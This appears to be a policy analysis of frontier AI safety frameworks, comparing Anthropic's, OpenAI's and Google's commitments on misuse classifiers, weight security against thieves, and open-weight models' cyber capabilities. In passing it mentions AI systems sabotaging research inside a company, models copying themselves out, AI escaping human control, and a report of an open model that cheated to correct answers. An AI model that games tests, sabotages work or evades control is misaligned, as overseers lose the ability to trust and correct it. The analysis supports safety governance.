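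The "uniquely" test that Stelling and colleagues found in Meta's framework has a similar weakness. If a competitor's model enabled the same threat, Meta's model could fall below the threshold before Meta considered relaxing its safeguards.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes using the added-risk measure only for dangers that exist without AI, which offers a way to choose between baselines. This rule would be awkward for OpenAI, which tracks a risk only if it is "net new", meaning that people couldn't cause the same harm without frontier AI. The two documents define new dangers differently, since OpenAI also counts a familiar kind of attack as new if AI makes it much cheaper or larger. But for a danger that is new under both definitions, such as an AI system escaping human control, OpenAI's clause could not apply under the proposal.

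## The case for a fixed core and a conditional layer

A developer can also keep some safeguards whatever its rivals do and let the others follow the industry. Anthropic has done this since February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed it not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company now makes fewer commitments on its own and treats the rest as work for the whole industry.

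### The company's plan and the industry's

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, pairs each of four capability thresholds with two lists of measures. "Our plan as a company" covers what Anthropic expects to achieve regardless of what other companies do. The industry-wide recommendations are the measures it thinks all frontier developers would have to take to keep catastrophic risk reliably low. Anthropic uses the recommendations to guide its planning and lobbying, but won't promise to follow them on its own.

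| Threshold | Anthropic's plan | Industry-wide recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve current protections, called ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams don't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| AI replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses, plus advice to policymakers | A similar argument that also covers well-resourced attackers |
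| AI systems have enough access and autonomy to carry out disastrous sabotage | Report on the systems' abilities, tendencies, monitoring and risk | A strong argument that the systems won't do so |
| AI automates or dramatically speeds up AI research | Security research, central logs, alignment tests, better attacks on its own safeguards, and externally reviewed reports | A strong argument that covers hostile states, malicious insiders and the AI systems themselves |

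Anthropic's plans fall further short of its recommendations as you go down the table. For known weapons, it expects its protections to meet the industry standard, though it won't guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting. For automated research, it recommends security that could withstand well-resourced attackers, but promises only to pursue ambitious projects to find out how to achieve it.

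The table has no row for cyberattacks. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 removed nuclear and radiological risks and all references to cyber operations. Anthropic had been assessing cyber operations without making them a formal category. If a rival dropped its cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic could loosen its own without breaking its promise about ASL-3.

### What ASL-3 contains

ASL-3, or AI Safety Level 3, combines misuse safeguards with weight security. The safeguards Anthropic lists include classifiers at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which it trained on examples generated from written rules about what to allow and block. Trusted users can get exemptions from the classifiers. Anthropic also looks for jailbreaks, or ways of getting round a model's restrictions, by commissioning attacks, paying outsiders who find weaknesses and gathering intelligence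 about threats. ASL-3 also includes "a number of noteworthy security controls".

A plan from October 2024 that Anthropic (2026) keeps on its policy page gives more detail, though it was never binding. One set of classifiers would check text while the model was writing it. A cheap model would then scan conversations more slowly and pass anything suspicious to a stronger one. Staff would get only temporary access to the model weights, with a colleague's approval, and Anthropic would plant fake weights to catch intruders.

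Anthropic may change the specifics on this list as long as the measures remain "equally or more robust". That lets it replace an outdated classifier, but someone has to judge whether the replacement is as good. New misuse safeguards can be compared with the first Constitutional Classifiers. The security controls have no equally clear point of comparison, and in 2025 Anthropic had already narrowed the range of insiders they must stop.

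### Three situations in which Anthropic would do more

Appendix A of Anthropic's policy describes three situations in which competitors' conduct adds to what Anthropic must do. In two of them, Anthropic must delay development and release if necessary.

Those two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by its threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic meets the threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate, the speedup is plausibly due to AI doing much of the research, and the trend looks likely to accelerate further.

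If Anthropic has such a model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The obligation ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If the nearest rival is six months behind and keeps working, the delay can last only about six months, even if the safeguards aren't ready.

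Anthropic must also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors that have, or will soon have, highly capable models can make strong safety arguments. It then has to match or exceed their overall risk reduction before going ahead. If even one of these competitors can't make a strong safety argument, this commitment doesn't apply. Because the standard is overall risk reduction, Anthropic could apparently make up for weaker weight security with better classifiers.

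The remaining situation, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling", can arise with only one careful competitor and applies to models of any capability. If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but it doesn't have to delay anything in the meantime.

None of this requires a delay when Anthropic is roughly level with its rivals and one of them has weak safeguards, which is the case that matters most here. Anthropic would still "strongly consider" pausing if its own models seemed unsafe, but it could choose not to. Only the company's plan would apply regardless of what its rivals did.

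### A first test in November 2026

According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in a share prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold for automated research. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that this model had probably not crossed the threshold by itself.

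The threshold is hard to apply. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed it by mid-July, although the risk of catastrophe from them was low. According to Zinner, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then. Anthropic has revised the definition twice since February and admits that it has "proven difficult to operationalize".

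The commitments in Appendix A could apply if Anthropic expects a highly capable model imminently. But Dima (2026) reports in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* that the leading American developers are often only a few months apart. It would therefore be hard to find clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, or strong evidence that every competitor is careful. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold.

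Anthropic did slow down, however. According to Dima, it added six weeks to the development of each new model, before large-scale training, to check its safety mechanisms. The measure runs until January, when the company will decide whether to extend it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes the company's recent steps as "voluntary and unilateral" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). So a developer can accept some delay without a clause requiring it, at least when the delay is short enough for the developer to remain competitive.

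### Approval for marginal-risk arguments

Anthropic assesses the danger from its models in Risk Reports, published every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, normally approve each report and then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If marginal-risk reasoning plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report.

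Anthropic must also publish more of its reasoning if it judges that the industry's absolute risk is high and relies even partly on marginal risk to justify continuing. It has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it sees in continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

These rules make it harder for one or two executives to decide privately that a rival's carelessness excuses their own. But Anthropic doesn't specify who judges whether the reasoning played a major role. And because a Risk Report covers models the company has already deployed, the board and the trust might approve the reasoning behind a model only after people are using it.

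### What Anthropic has not fixed

Anthropic hasn't committed to the "strong argument" standard in the recommendations, except when Appendix A applies. It also hasn't specified what would count as a strong argument, and it concedes that companies' ideas of good risk assessment may differ greatly.

Security near RAND's level 4, which Williams and Freund describe as protection against theft by states, is also only a recommendation. Anthropic had presented it as its own commitment under the old policy.

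Many of the measures in the company's plan come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic says are "not hard commitments". Anthropic intends not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it, but it can change the goals. So the plan's promises differ in strength, and readers can't tell which are firmer from the words "we will".

The goals can still produce results. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company wanted an internal method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic completed this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with the programme's results from April to September, and then removed it from the Roadmap. That is a good outcome, but meeting the goal once does not commit the company to maintaining that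 standard.

The fixed part has a gap as well. Williams and Freund point out that it's unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it couldn't meet even its unilateral commitments. The board can also change the policy after consulting the trust, provided Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect.

### Why Anthropic split its policy

Anthropic's main reason for making some safeguards conditional is the one it gives for not pausing alone. If a careful company stops, careless ones may take the lead. This argument is strongest for protections that would take years to build and much weaker for those a company already has. A fixed core can therefore consist largely of existing protections.

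Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it in a post that Williams and Freund discuss. He stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken and argued that the highest level of security on RAND's scale isn't currently possible. He also thought sufficient regulation was unlikely. If he is right, a promise to reach that level would amount to a promise to stop, which Anthropic didn't expect to keep.

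The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to conclude that it had not crossed a higher threshold, since crossing one could require very expensive safeguards or a pause. Separating the assessment from the obligation makes it easier to be candid. Anthropic's announcement in November that it had met a threshold fits this argument, because the company might once have had strong reasons to avoid that conclusion. But its models had also improved and the threshold had changed, so the announcement doesn't show that the change in incentives caused it.

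The drawback of this candour is that a warning has fewer consequences. If a developer does not have to act when it finds a serious risk, the finding matters only as far as employees, regulators or the public act on it.

Amodei has a more hopeful reason for letting part of a policy follow the industry, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If standards rose across the industry, Anthropic would face the same pressure. This account comes from the company that benefits from it. The pressure also works best for practices that recruits and customers can see, and few of them could judge how well a company protects its model weights.

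### What Williams and Freund make of it

Williams and Freund, writing for themselves and not for GovAI, disliked the new policy at first but changed their minds after studying it. They value the Risk Reports, which cover models used only inside the company as well as public ones. They also like the Roadmap because its concrete goals are easier to judge than Anthropic's old, loosely defined commitments for future models.

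Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have drawn scrutiny, and keeping it would have shown the world that the company thought the danger was serious. They don't expect a Risk Report with the same conclusion to get the same reaction. However, they had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

They also think the fixed core could be larger with little downside. For instance, Anthropic could guarantee minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, or require board approval before deploying models above a certain capability, and still compete. The policy requires outside review of Risk Reports only when the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it, or when Anthropic has a highly capable model and has removed important information from the public version. Otherwise, the company largely assesses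 its own work.

### Four ways to draw the core

A developer could define its core by type of safeguard, for example by promising never to weaken its weight security. Outsiders can easily understand such a promise, and it applies to every danger at once, but weight security alone doesn't prevent jailbreaks. When Anthropic considered known biological and chemical weapons, it judged that people were more likely to get an unguarded model through a jailbreak than by stealing one.

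A core defined by threat can cover both routes, and Anthropic's promise about chemical and biological weapons does. But such a core leaves out threats that aren't on the list, and its scope depends on how the developer defines those that are. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set the threshold for new weapons at AI that significantly helps attackers cause far more damage than COVID-19 did. Since May 2026, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough, but the requirement for the model is higher, because it must be able to substitute for one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic said the new definition tracks the threat better, and perhaps it does, but the company changed what a fixed promise covers without changing the promise itself.

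Another option is to fix a level of protection, as Anthropic does when it promises classifiers no weaker than its first ones. Such a floor is easier to test than a promise to be safe, but risk can still rise as models improve. If a classifier lets through one dangerous request in a hundred, and a newer model's answers are ten times as likely to lead to a successful attack, the risk is ten times as high even though the classifier is as good as before. A developer could instead fix the acceptable level of risk, so that protection had to improve with the model. It would then have to measure the risk, which is much harder than testing a classifier, and might have to stop if it couldn't reduce the risk.

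A core can also consist of procedures. Anthropic promises regular Risk Reports, unredacted copies for at least 200 employees and a roughly annual outside check on whether it has followed its own procedures. These promises take little effort to keep, and a developer has little reason to drop them whatever its rivals do, because it still benefits from knowing how dangerous its own models are. But a company can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model.

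Anthropic's core combines a threat, a level and some procedures. This makes sense, because the procedures make outsiders more likely to notice if the level falls.

### Where the floor stops the fall

The difference between an absolute and a relative floor is largest when a rival's protection is poor. On the invented 0-to-10 scale, suppose a careful developer is at 10 and its rival drops to 4 and then to 2. A relative floor one point above the rival lets the developer drop to 5 and then to 3, while an absolute floor of 7 keeps it at 7 or higher.

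| Rival's level | Relative floor (one point above) | Absolute floor | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 10 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The relative floor is stricter when the rival is careful. A developer that adopted both floors would have to stay at 10 while its rival was at 9, and could never go below 7.

OpenAI's condition that a change must not meaningfully increase overall risk could also stop the first fall, from 10 to 5. Suppose this fall would raise the chance of catastrophe from 4% to 5%, and the company considers an increase of half a percentage point meaningful. The relative floor would permit the change, but the condition would forbid it. If the company estimated the increase at only 0.3 points, the condition would permit it too. An absolute floor would still prevent the change, because the developer chose that floor before it had a rival to catch up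 with.

That rigidity is wasteful if the safeguard has become useless, so an absolute floor makes most sense where dropping a safeguard that is still needed would be worse than keeping a useless one.

No developer has a real 0-to-10 scale, so a usable floor has to refer to something people can test. Anthropic's comparison with its first classifiers could serve as that reference if independent testers attacked the old and new systems and published how much effort each took to break.

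## Whether weight security still protects after a rival drops its own

Weight security is an obvious candidate to stay fixed, partly because a developer can define the minimum level of security by naming the attackers it must stop. Whether it should stay fixed depends on how much danger a theft would add when a rival's model is already poorly protected.

### What a thief gets

A model's weights contain the results of everything that went into training it. In a study of how to secure weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs and, by the estimate RAND used, could run a stolen model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure that the weights fit into, but might be able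 to infer it from the weights.

The developer's classifiers run on its own servers, so a thief's copy doesn't have them. Nobody monitors the thief's conversations or closes the thief's account. The thief may also be able to remove the refusals the developer trained into the model.

### Five levels of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by their resources and skill and defines a security level, or SL, for each group. A system reaches a level if it can probably stop that level's group and all the weaker ones.

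| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack indiscriminately | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying weights difficult, two independent layers of security |
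| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers |

In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable. The 32 experts it interviewed largely agreed on the lower levels but not on the top two. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. She was guessing, because companies don't publish their security levels.

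Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard differs from RAND's SL3, despite the similar name. SL3 is meant to stop attackers including insiders, whereas Anthropic's 2025 policy did not require ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders.

A promise to stay at SL3 would be easy to understand but hard to check. Strong security in one area doesn't make up for weak security in another, so a thief could bypass the other protections by stealing a forgotten copy of the weights from a less secure machine. An outside tester would have to look for such gaps as a thief would.

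### Why the other safeguards depend on it

Suppose a developer promises to keep its misuse safeguards whatever rivals do, but makes no such promise about its weight security. If it then relaxes that security and someone steals the model, the safeguards won't apply to the stolen copy. Internal-use controls have the same problem, since they govern only the copies a company runs itself. Google also counts security as protection against a model copying itself out of the company.

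The other safeguards therefore depend on weight security, but it can't replace them. When Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 standard, it reasoned that the danger from AI doing AI research came mostly from systems sabotaging work inside the company. Securing the weights does little to prevent such sabotage.

Weight theft is also permanent. A developer that loosens a classifier can tighten it again and stop further misuse, but raising weight security again doesn't recover a stolen copy. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. A developer may not know that its weights were stolen, because most intrusions by sophisticated groups such as state hackers last for years before anyone finds them. So a developer can't safely relax weight security for a few months to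 see whether a rival changes course.

The developer also has a selfish reason to protect its weights, since a thief gets its model without paying to develop it. But the weights are only part of the developer's lead. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, which someone can sometimes pass on in a brief conversation. A competitor with that know-how may be able to build the next model, while the weights alone provide only the current one. This difference matters less once a model can do AI research by itself. Google warns that anyone with such a model and enough computing power could quickly reach much greater capabilities.

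Companies acting in their own interest probably won't provide as much security as the public needs. If a stolen model helps someone carry out an attack, most of the harm falls on people outside the company, while the company bears the inconvenience of preventing the theft. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity and convenience significantly more than the levels below it. A company might therefore protect itself well against industrial spies, but not well enough to keep out a state.

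### When the rival's model is easier to steal

A thief who wants an unguarded model to help make a weapon doesn't care which company built it. If a rival has published an equally capable model, the thief can download that one, so the developer's weight security prevents very little misuse.

A rival with poor security hasn't necessarily lost its model, however. Suppose a thief has a 10% chance of stealing a well-protected model within a year and a 50% chance of stealing a poorly protected one (the figures are invented). The thief tries to steal equally capable models from a developer and its rival, and the two attempts are independent. The table gives the chance that the thief gets at least one unguarded model.

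| The rival's model | Developer keeps its security | Developer relaxes its security | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well protected | 19% | 55% | 36 points |
| Poorly protected | 55% | 75% | 20 points |
| Published | 100% | 100% | None |

Relaxing security does less damage after the rival has relaxed its own, but it still adds 20 points. It adds nothing only when the rival's model is already public.

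The result changes if the thief has the resources for only one attempt, because security then depends on the weakest link, as with Varian's city wall. The thief would choose the rival's poorly protected model and succeed half the time. If the developer relaxed its security too, both models would be equally easy targets, and the thief would still succeed half the time.

Some thieves won't switch to a less secure rival, though. A disgruntled employee of one company usually has no access to another's weights, and a spy who wants a particular company's best model gains little from stealing a worse one. A rival's weaker security doesn't make either of them less dangerous to the developer. RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

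Google points out that the groups with few or moderate resources who would gain most from AI help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons are unlikely to be able to steal a model themselves. They would be more likely to get a model without safeguards after someone else had stolen and published it. One published model would be enough for all of them, so a rival's leak matters most for this kind of misuse.

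### Google's case for acting together

Google DeepMind (2025) called the security of advanced AI a "collective-action problem" in which one developer's measures lose much of their social value if others don't adopt them. In version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, Google recommends a minimum security level for each dangerous capability but similarly says the recommendations will be "of limited social utility" unless the entire field applies them.

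Google recommends SL2, with extra measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, for models that substantially help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. It recommends SL3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress. It recommends SL4 for a model that can fully automate the work of any of Google's AI research teams, but emphasises that the whole field must adopt SL4.

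Google's view is persuasive if equally capable models are already public, or if every thief goes for the easiest target. It goes too far if a developer's model is much more capable than anything a thief can already get, because that company's security then keeps a new danger out of thieves' hands even if nobody else has adopted the same standard.

Google partly allows for this, since it may lower a recommended security level if, for example, its model isn't meaningfully more capable than publicly available models with weaker security. But a model can be available to the public through a website while its weights remain secret, so a rival's weak security could justify a reduction before anyone had stolen the rival's weights.

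Google can also accept security below the recommended level if it judges that its protection at least matches that of similar models. Its minimum for weight security therefore depends on its competitors, and it is lower than OpenAI's because OpenAI promises to stay more protective than its rival. If several companies followed Google's rule, each could cite the others as a reason not to move to SL4.

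### Attackers outside a safety regime

Anthropic's recommendations for the industry also make the required security depend on others, though differently. For models that automate AI research, they recommend security roughly at SL4, calibrated to the strongest plausible attackers "who are not bound by a credible industry-wide safety regime". Those inside the regime wouldn't need to treat one another as threats to their weights.

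For example, suppose three countries have leading AI developers and all three join a regime that each trusts. The most dangerous remaining attackers might then be criminals, and SL3 could be enough. If one country left, its intelligence agencies would become a threat again, and developers in the other two would need SL4. A rival's bad conduct can therefore require stronger protection under Anthropic's recommendation, whereas it can allow weaker protection under OpenAI's clause.

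In deciding how to secure its weights, Anthropic looks at who might steal them, not at how well rivals protect theirs. A developer could define a fixed core the same way, by promising to stop a certain class of attacker for as long as that class remained a threat. The promise would depend on outside threats, but a rival's carelessness alone wouldn't weaken it.

The word "credible" is the weak point, because a government can sign an agreement and keep spying, and a developer that wants to save money has a reason to believe the agreement is working.

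### Anthropic's measures in November 2026

Anthropic has strengthened its weight security without waiting for its rivals. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Amodei wanted time to "improve the security guarding its model weights" and that no particular incident prompted the delay.

Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. The company plans to move more of its research into similar environments to protect its algorithmic secrets, which suggests that it sees the same gap between weights and know-how that RAND describes. It is also replacing software from outside suppliers with its own, partly with Claude's help. RAND lists strict limits on software suppliers among its SL5 measures, but that alone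 doesn't put a company at that level.

Amodei also reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It's unclear from this total how many could have helped a thief reach the weights. He described the number as typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry. If so, developers that haven't searched as thoroughly probably have many similar flaws, which thieves can also use AI tools to find.

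Anthropic took these measures while near the front, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do after falling behind, when it would have less of a lead to protect and more reason to save money. Amodei doesn't think voluntary commitments are enough. He wants legislation because, he argues, one company's failure could endanger the public even if most others followed safety standards.

### How far ahead the model is

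The case for keeping weight security fixed depends mainly on how far a developer's model is ahead of the best model a thief could already run without safeguards. This can be very different from its lead over competitors. Two leading companies could be level with each other but well ahead of any model people can download, so stealing from either would give a thief something better.

Suppose the best downloadable model is nine months behind the developer's. Someone who steals the developer's model on its first day can use its abilities without safeguards nine months before anyone else can, while a theft eight months later gives only a one-month lead. After nine months, protecting that model does little to prevent misuse, but by then the developer probably has a newer one. The lead is usually greatest before release, so a promise to protect the weights only from release onward would miss the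 period when a theft could do the most harm.

A developer could therefore promise to protect each model until an equally capable one was public, however careless its rivals became. The promise would have to compare models on each dangerous ability separately, because a public model might match the developer's at hacking but not at biology. Outsiders could check this condition fairly easily, since anyone can test a model they can download.

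The promise would still be imperfect, because a thief might have secretly stolen a rival's model. The developer would then protect its own model for longer than necessary, at some cost. But if it wrongly assumed such a theft and relaxed its security, its own weights could be stolen, which it could not undo.

The promise is easiest to make at a security level the developer already meets, since a company at SL3 that promised to reach SL4 before training its next model might have to pause for a long time.

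## Whether misuse safeguards still protect after a rival drops its own

An attacker doesn't need to steal an unguarded model if a rival already offers one. If one company's classifier blocks a request for help with an attack, the attacker can take the request to the rival's model. Economists call this substitution, and it makes misuse safeguards the easiest kind to dismiss as useless once a rival drops its own.

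An attacker will look for the least protected model that is good enough for the job, even if it is far from the best one available. So a rival's unguarded model undermines only the safeguards against attacks it can help with. If it can write a convincing scam email but can't find an unknown flaw in a bank's software, other developers prevent little harm by blocking scam emails but still prevent a lot by blocking the search for flaws.

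### One clause, two answers

Suppose the yearly risk of a catastrophe from misuse is 0.2% while every leading developer blocks dangerous requests (the figures are invented). A rival then releases a model without these safeguards, and the risk rises to 2.0%. A careful developer considers dropping the same safeguards under a clause that, like OpenAI's, forbids a meaningful increase in overall risk. The developer counts an increase of half a percentage point as meaningful.

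| The careful developer's model | Risk if it keeps its safeguards | Risk if it drops them | Increase | Result under the clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No better than the rival's | 2.0% | 2.1% | 0.1 points | May relax |
| Clearly more capable | 2.0% | 3.5% | 1.5 points | May not relax |

Even if the rival behaves the same way, the effect of a careful developer dropping its safeguards depends on how its model compares with the rival's. If the two models are equally good, nearly everyone who would misuse the careful developer's model can already misuse the rival's. If the careful developer's model is clearly better, dropping its safeguards makes new attacks possible, and the rival's carelessness doesn't excuse that.

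So the clause gives relief to a developer whose model is level with or behind its rival's, but almost none to a developer that is ahead. A developer that wants to relax its safeguards therefore has a reason to describe its model as no better than the rival's, which would be hard to reconcile with its advertising.

### Who switches, and for how long

The increase of 0.1 points assumes that almost every attacker would switch to the rival's model. Suppose the careful developer's model is as capable as the rival's and would also add 1.8 points on its own without safeguards, and that the risk is proportional to the number of attackers who can misuse it. If 5% of attackers don't know about the rival's model or can't use it, the careful developer adds 0.09 points (5% of 1.8) by dropping its safeguards. If the share is 30%, it adds 0.54 points and the clause forbids the change.

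Professional cybercriminals probably compare their tools, while an amateur with a sudden violent idea may try only the chatbot already on their phone. Price is unlikely to stop either, because cloud companies rent out models that anyone can download, often for less than the leading American ones.

The expected increase also depends on how likely the rival is to restore its safeguards. A 25% chance brings the increase to 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 1.8, or about 0.53 points, which is again too much. A developer could avoid most of this problem by promising to restore its own safeguards whenever the rival does.

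The Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Until it published them, Moonshot could still have added a classifier or withdrawn the model. TechInformed confirms that the weights have since been published, so neither step would now affect downloaded copies. A developer would therefore have had a much stronger case for relaxing its safeguards because of Kimi K3 after the weights came out than before.

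### How far open models trail the best closed ones

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are the closest real equivalent to the unguarded rival in the example. Like stolen copies, downloaded models run without the developer's monitoring and classifiers. How far open models trail another developer's models in capability is therefore a rough measure of how much that developer's misuse safeguards still achieve.

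Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated the gap between the best open models and the best models of any kind in May 2026, using an index that combines results from many standard tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The gap averaged four months, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. This standard was lenient, because an open model counted as level with an earlier leader if it came out ahead in at least 5% of random resamplings of the test results. When Epoch AI required the open model to have a higher score outright, the gap grew to six months.

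Epoch AI's researchers think they may have understated the gap, partly because open models tend to do worse on private tests and partly because companies don't always release their best models. Unreleased models matter less here because outside users can't misuse them. A bigger limitation is that the index measures general ability, and an open model could be six months behind overall but only one month behind in a dangerous skill.

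*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, reports that leading open models trail the best closed ones in hacking by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short hacking tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, an open model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on them as the best closed models from four months earlier. The 7-month figure comes from a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in that attack as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

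AISI gives the network attack less weight because it has fewer tests of that kind, and its simulated networks have no active defenders. It also made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimates their abilities slightly.

Other groups have reached similar figures using different methods. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model's hacking ability matched that of a closed model released four months earlier. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research, a security research group, used 291 tasks and put the gap at about 5.7 months. The most recent estimate, made in October after Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which used a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cybersecurity.

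| Estimate | Ability measured | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Cyber | About 5.7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure doesn't show that the gap is widening, because the groups used different tests. It does suggest that the gap hasn't closed.

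### What a gap in months leaves out

Models a few months apart can differ greatly in ability. Lyptus Research estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. If open models trail the leading models by 5.7 months, they can handle tasks about half as long.

The difference is larger when closed models improve suddenly. CAISI scored models on how far they could get in turning a known flaw in Chrome into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 41% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which only selected organisations could use, scored 57%. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a similar test in July. In 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The best closed models reached it in 20 tasks on average.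 The developer of one of those models was in the second row of the invented example, and couldn't have used Kimi K3 to justify dropping its cyber safeguards.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October report in which GLM-5.3 used published security fixes to build working attacks on six versions of Firefox before users had received the updates. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. The security company Irregular tested the same model on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the model refused none and completed three, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

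In some tests, open models no longer trail closed ones. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that the Israeli company A Security had seven models look for flaws it had planted in web applications. The open model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them in every run, more than any of the five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI. A Security tested no Anthropic model.

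A harder test gave a different result. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* summarises a WIRED report on two simulated break-ins that the testing company Vals ran. A restricted OpenAI model achieved about 81% of the objectives overall, and DeepSeek's model achieved 73%. In the harder break-in, which required getting from one company's network into another's, OpenAI's model achieved 27 of 31 objectives and DeepSeek's achieved 21.

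The leading closed models have also improved. The record score on Epoch AI's general index was about 159 in May, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a new record of 174 in November.

So the substitution argument is now strong for finding ordinary flaws in websites and much weaker for long attacks across several networks. A developer could therefore relax its safeguards only for tasks that a public model already does about as well as its own. It would have to repeat the comparison for each new model, since a new model can outperform public ones on tasks where its predecessor no longer did.

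### Cyberattacks

A safeguard that will be obsolete in six months can still be useful now. AISI describes the interim as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before attackers get the same abilities without safeguards.

Some evidence suggests that defenders use this time well. In April 2026 Anthropic gave 13 large US companies early access to Mythos Preview. According to a summary Mediafax reproduced, a paper compared them with 267 Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic had barred, and found that the 13 disclosed about 120% more software flaws, or roughly 36 extra per company each month. Compared with 26 large companies outside China, they disclosed only about 40% more. Anthropic also chose the 13, so they may already have been unusually good at finding flaws.

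But the same safeguards can hinder other defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, of the non-profit SaferAI, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt.

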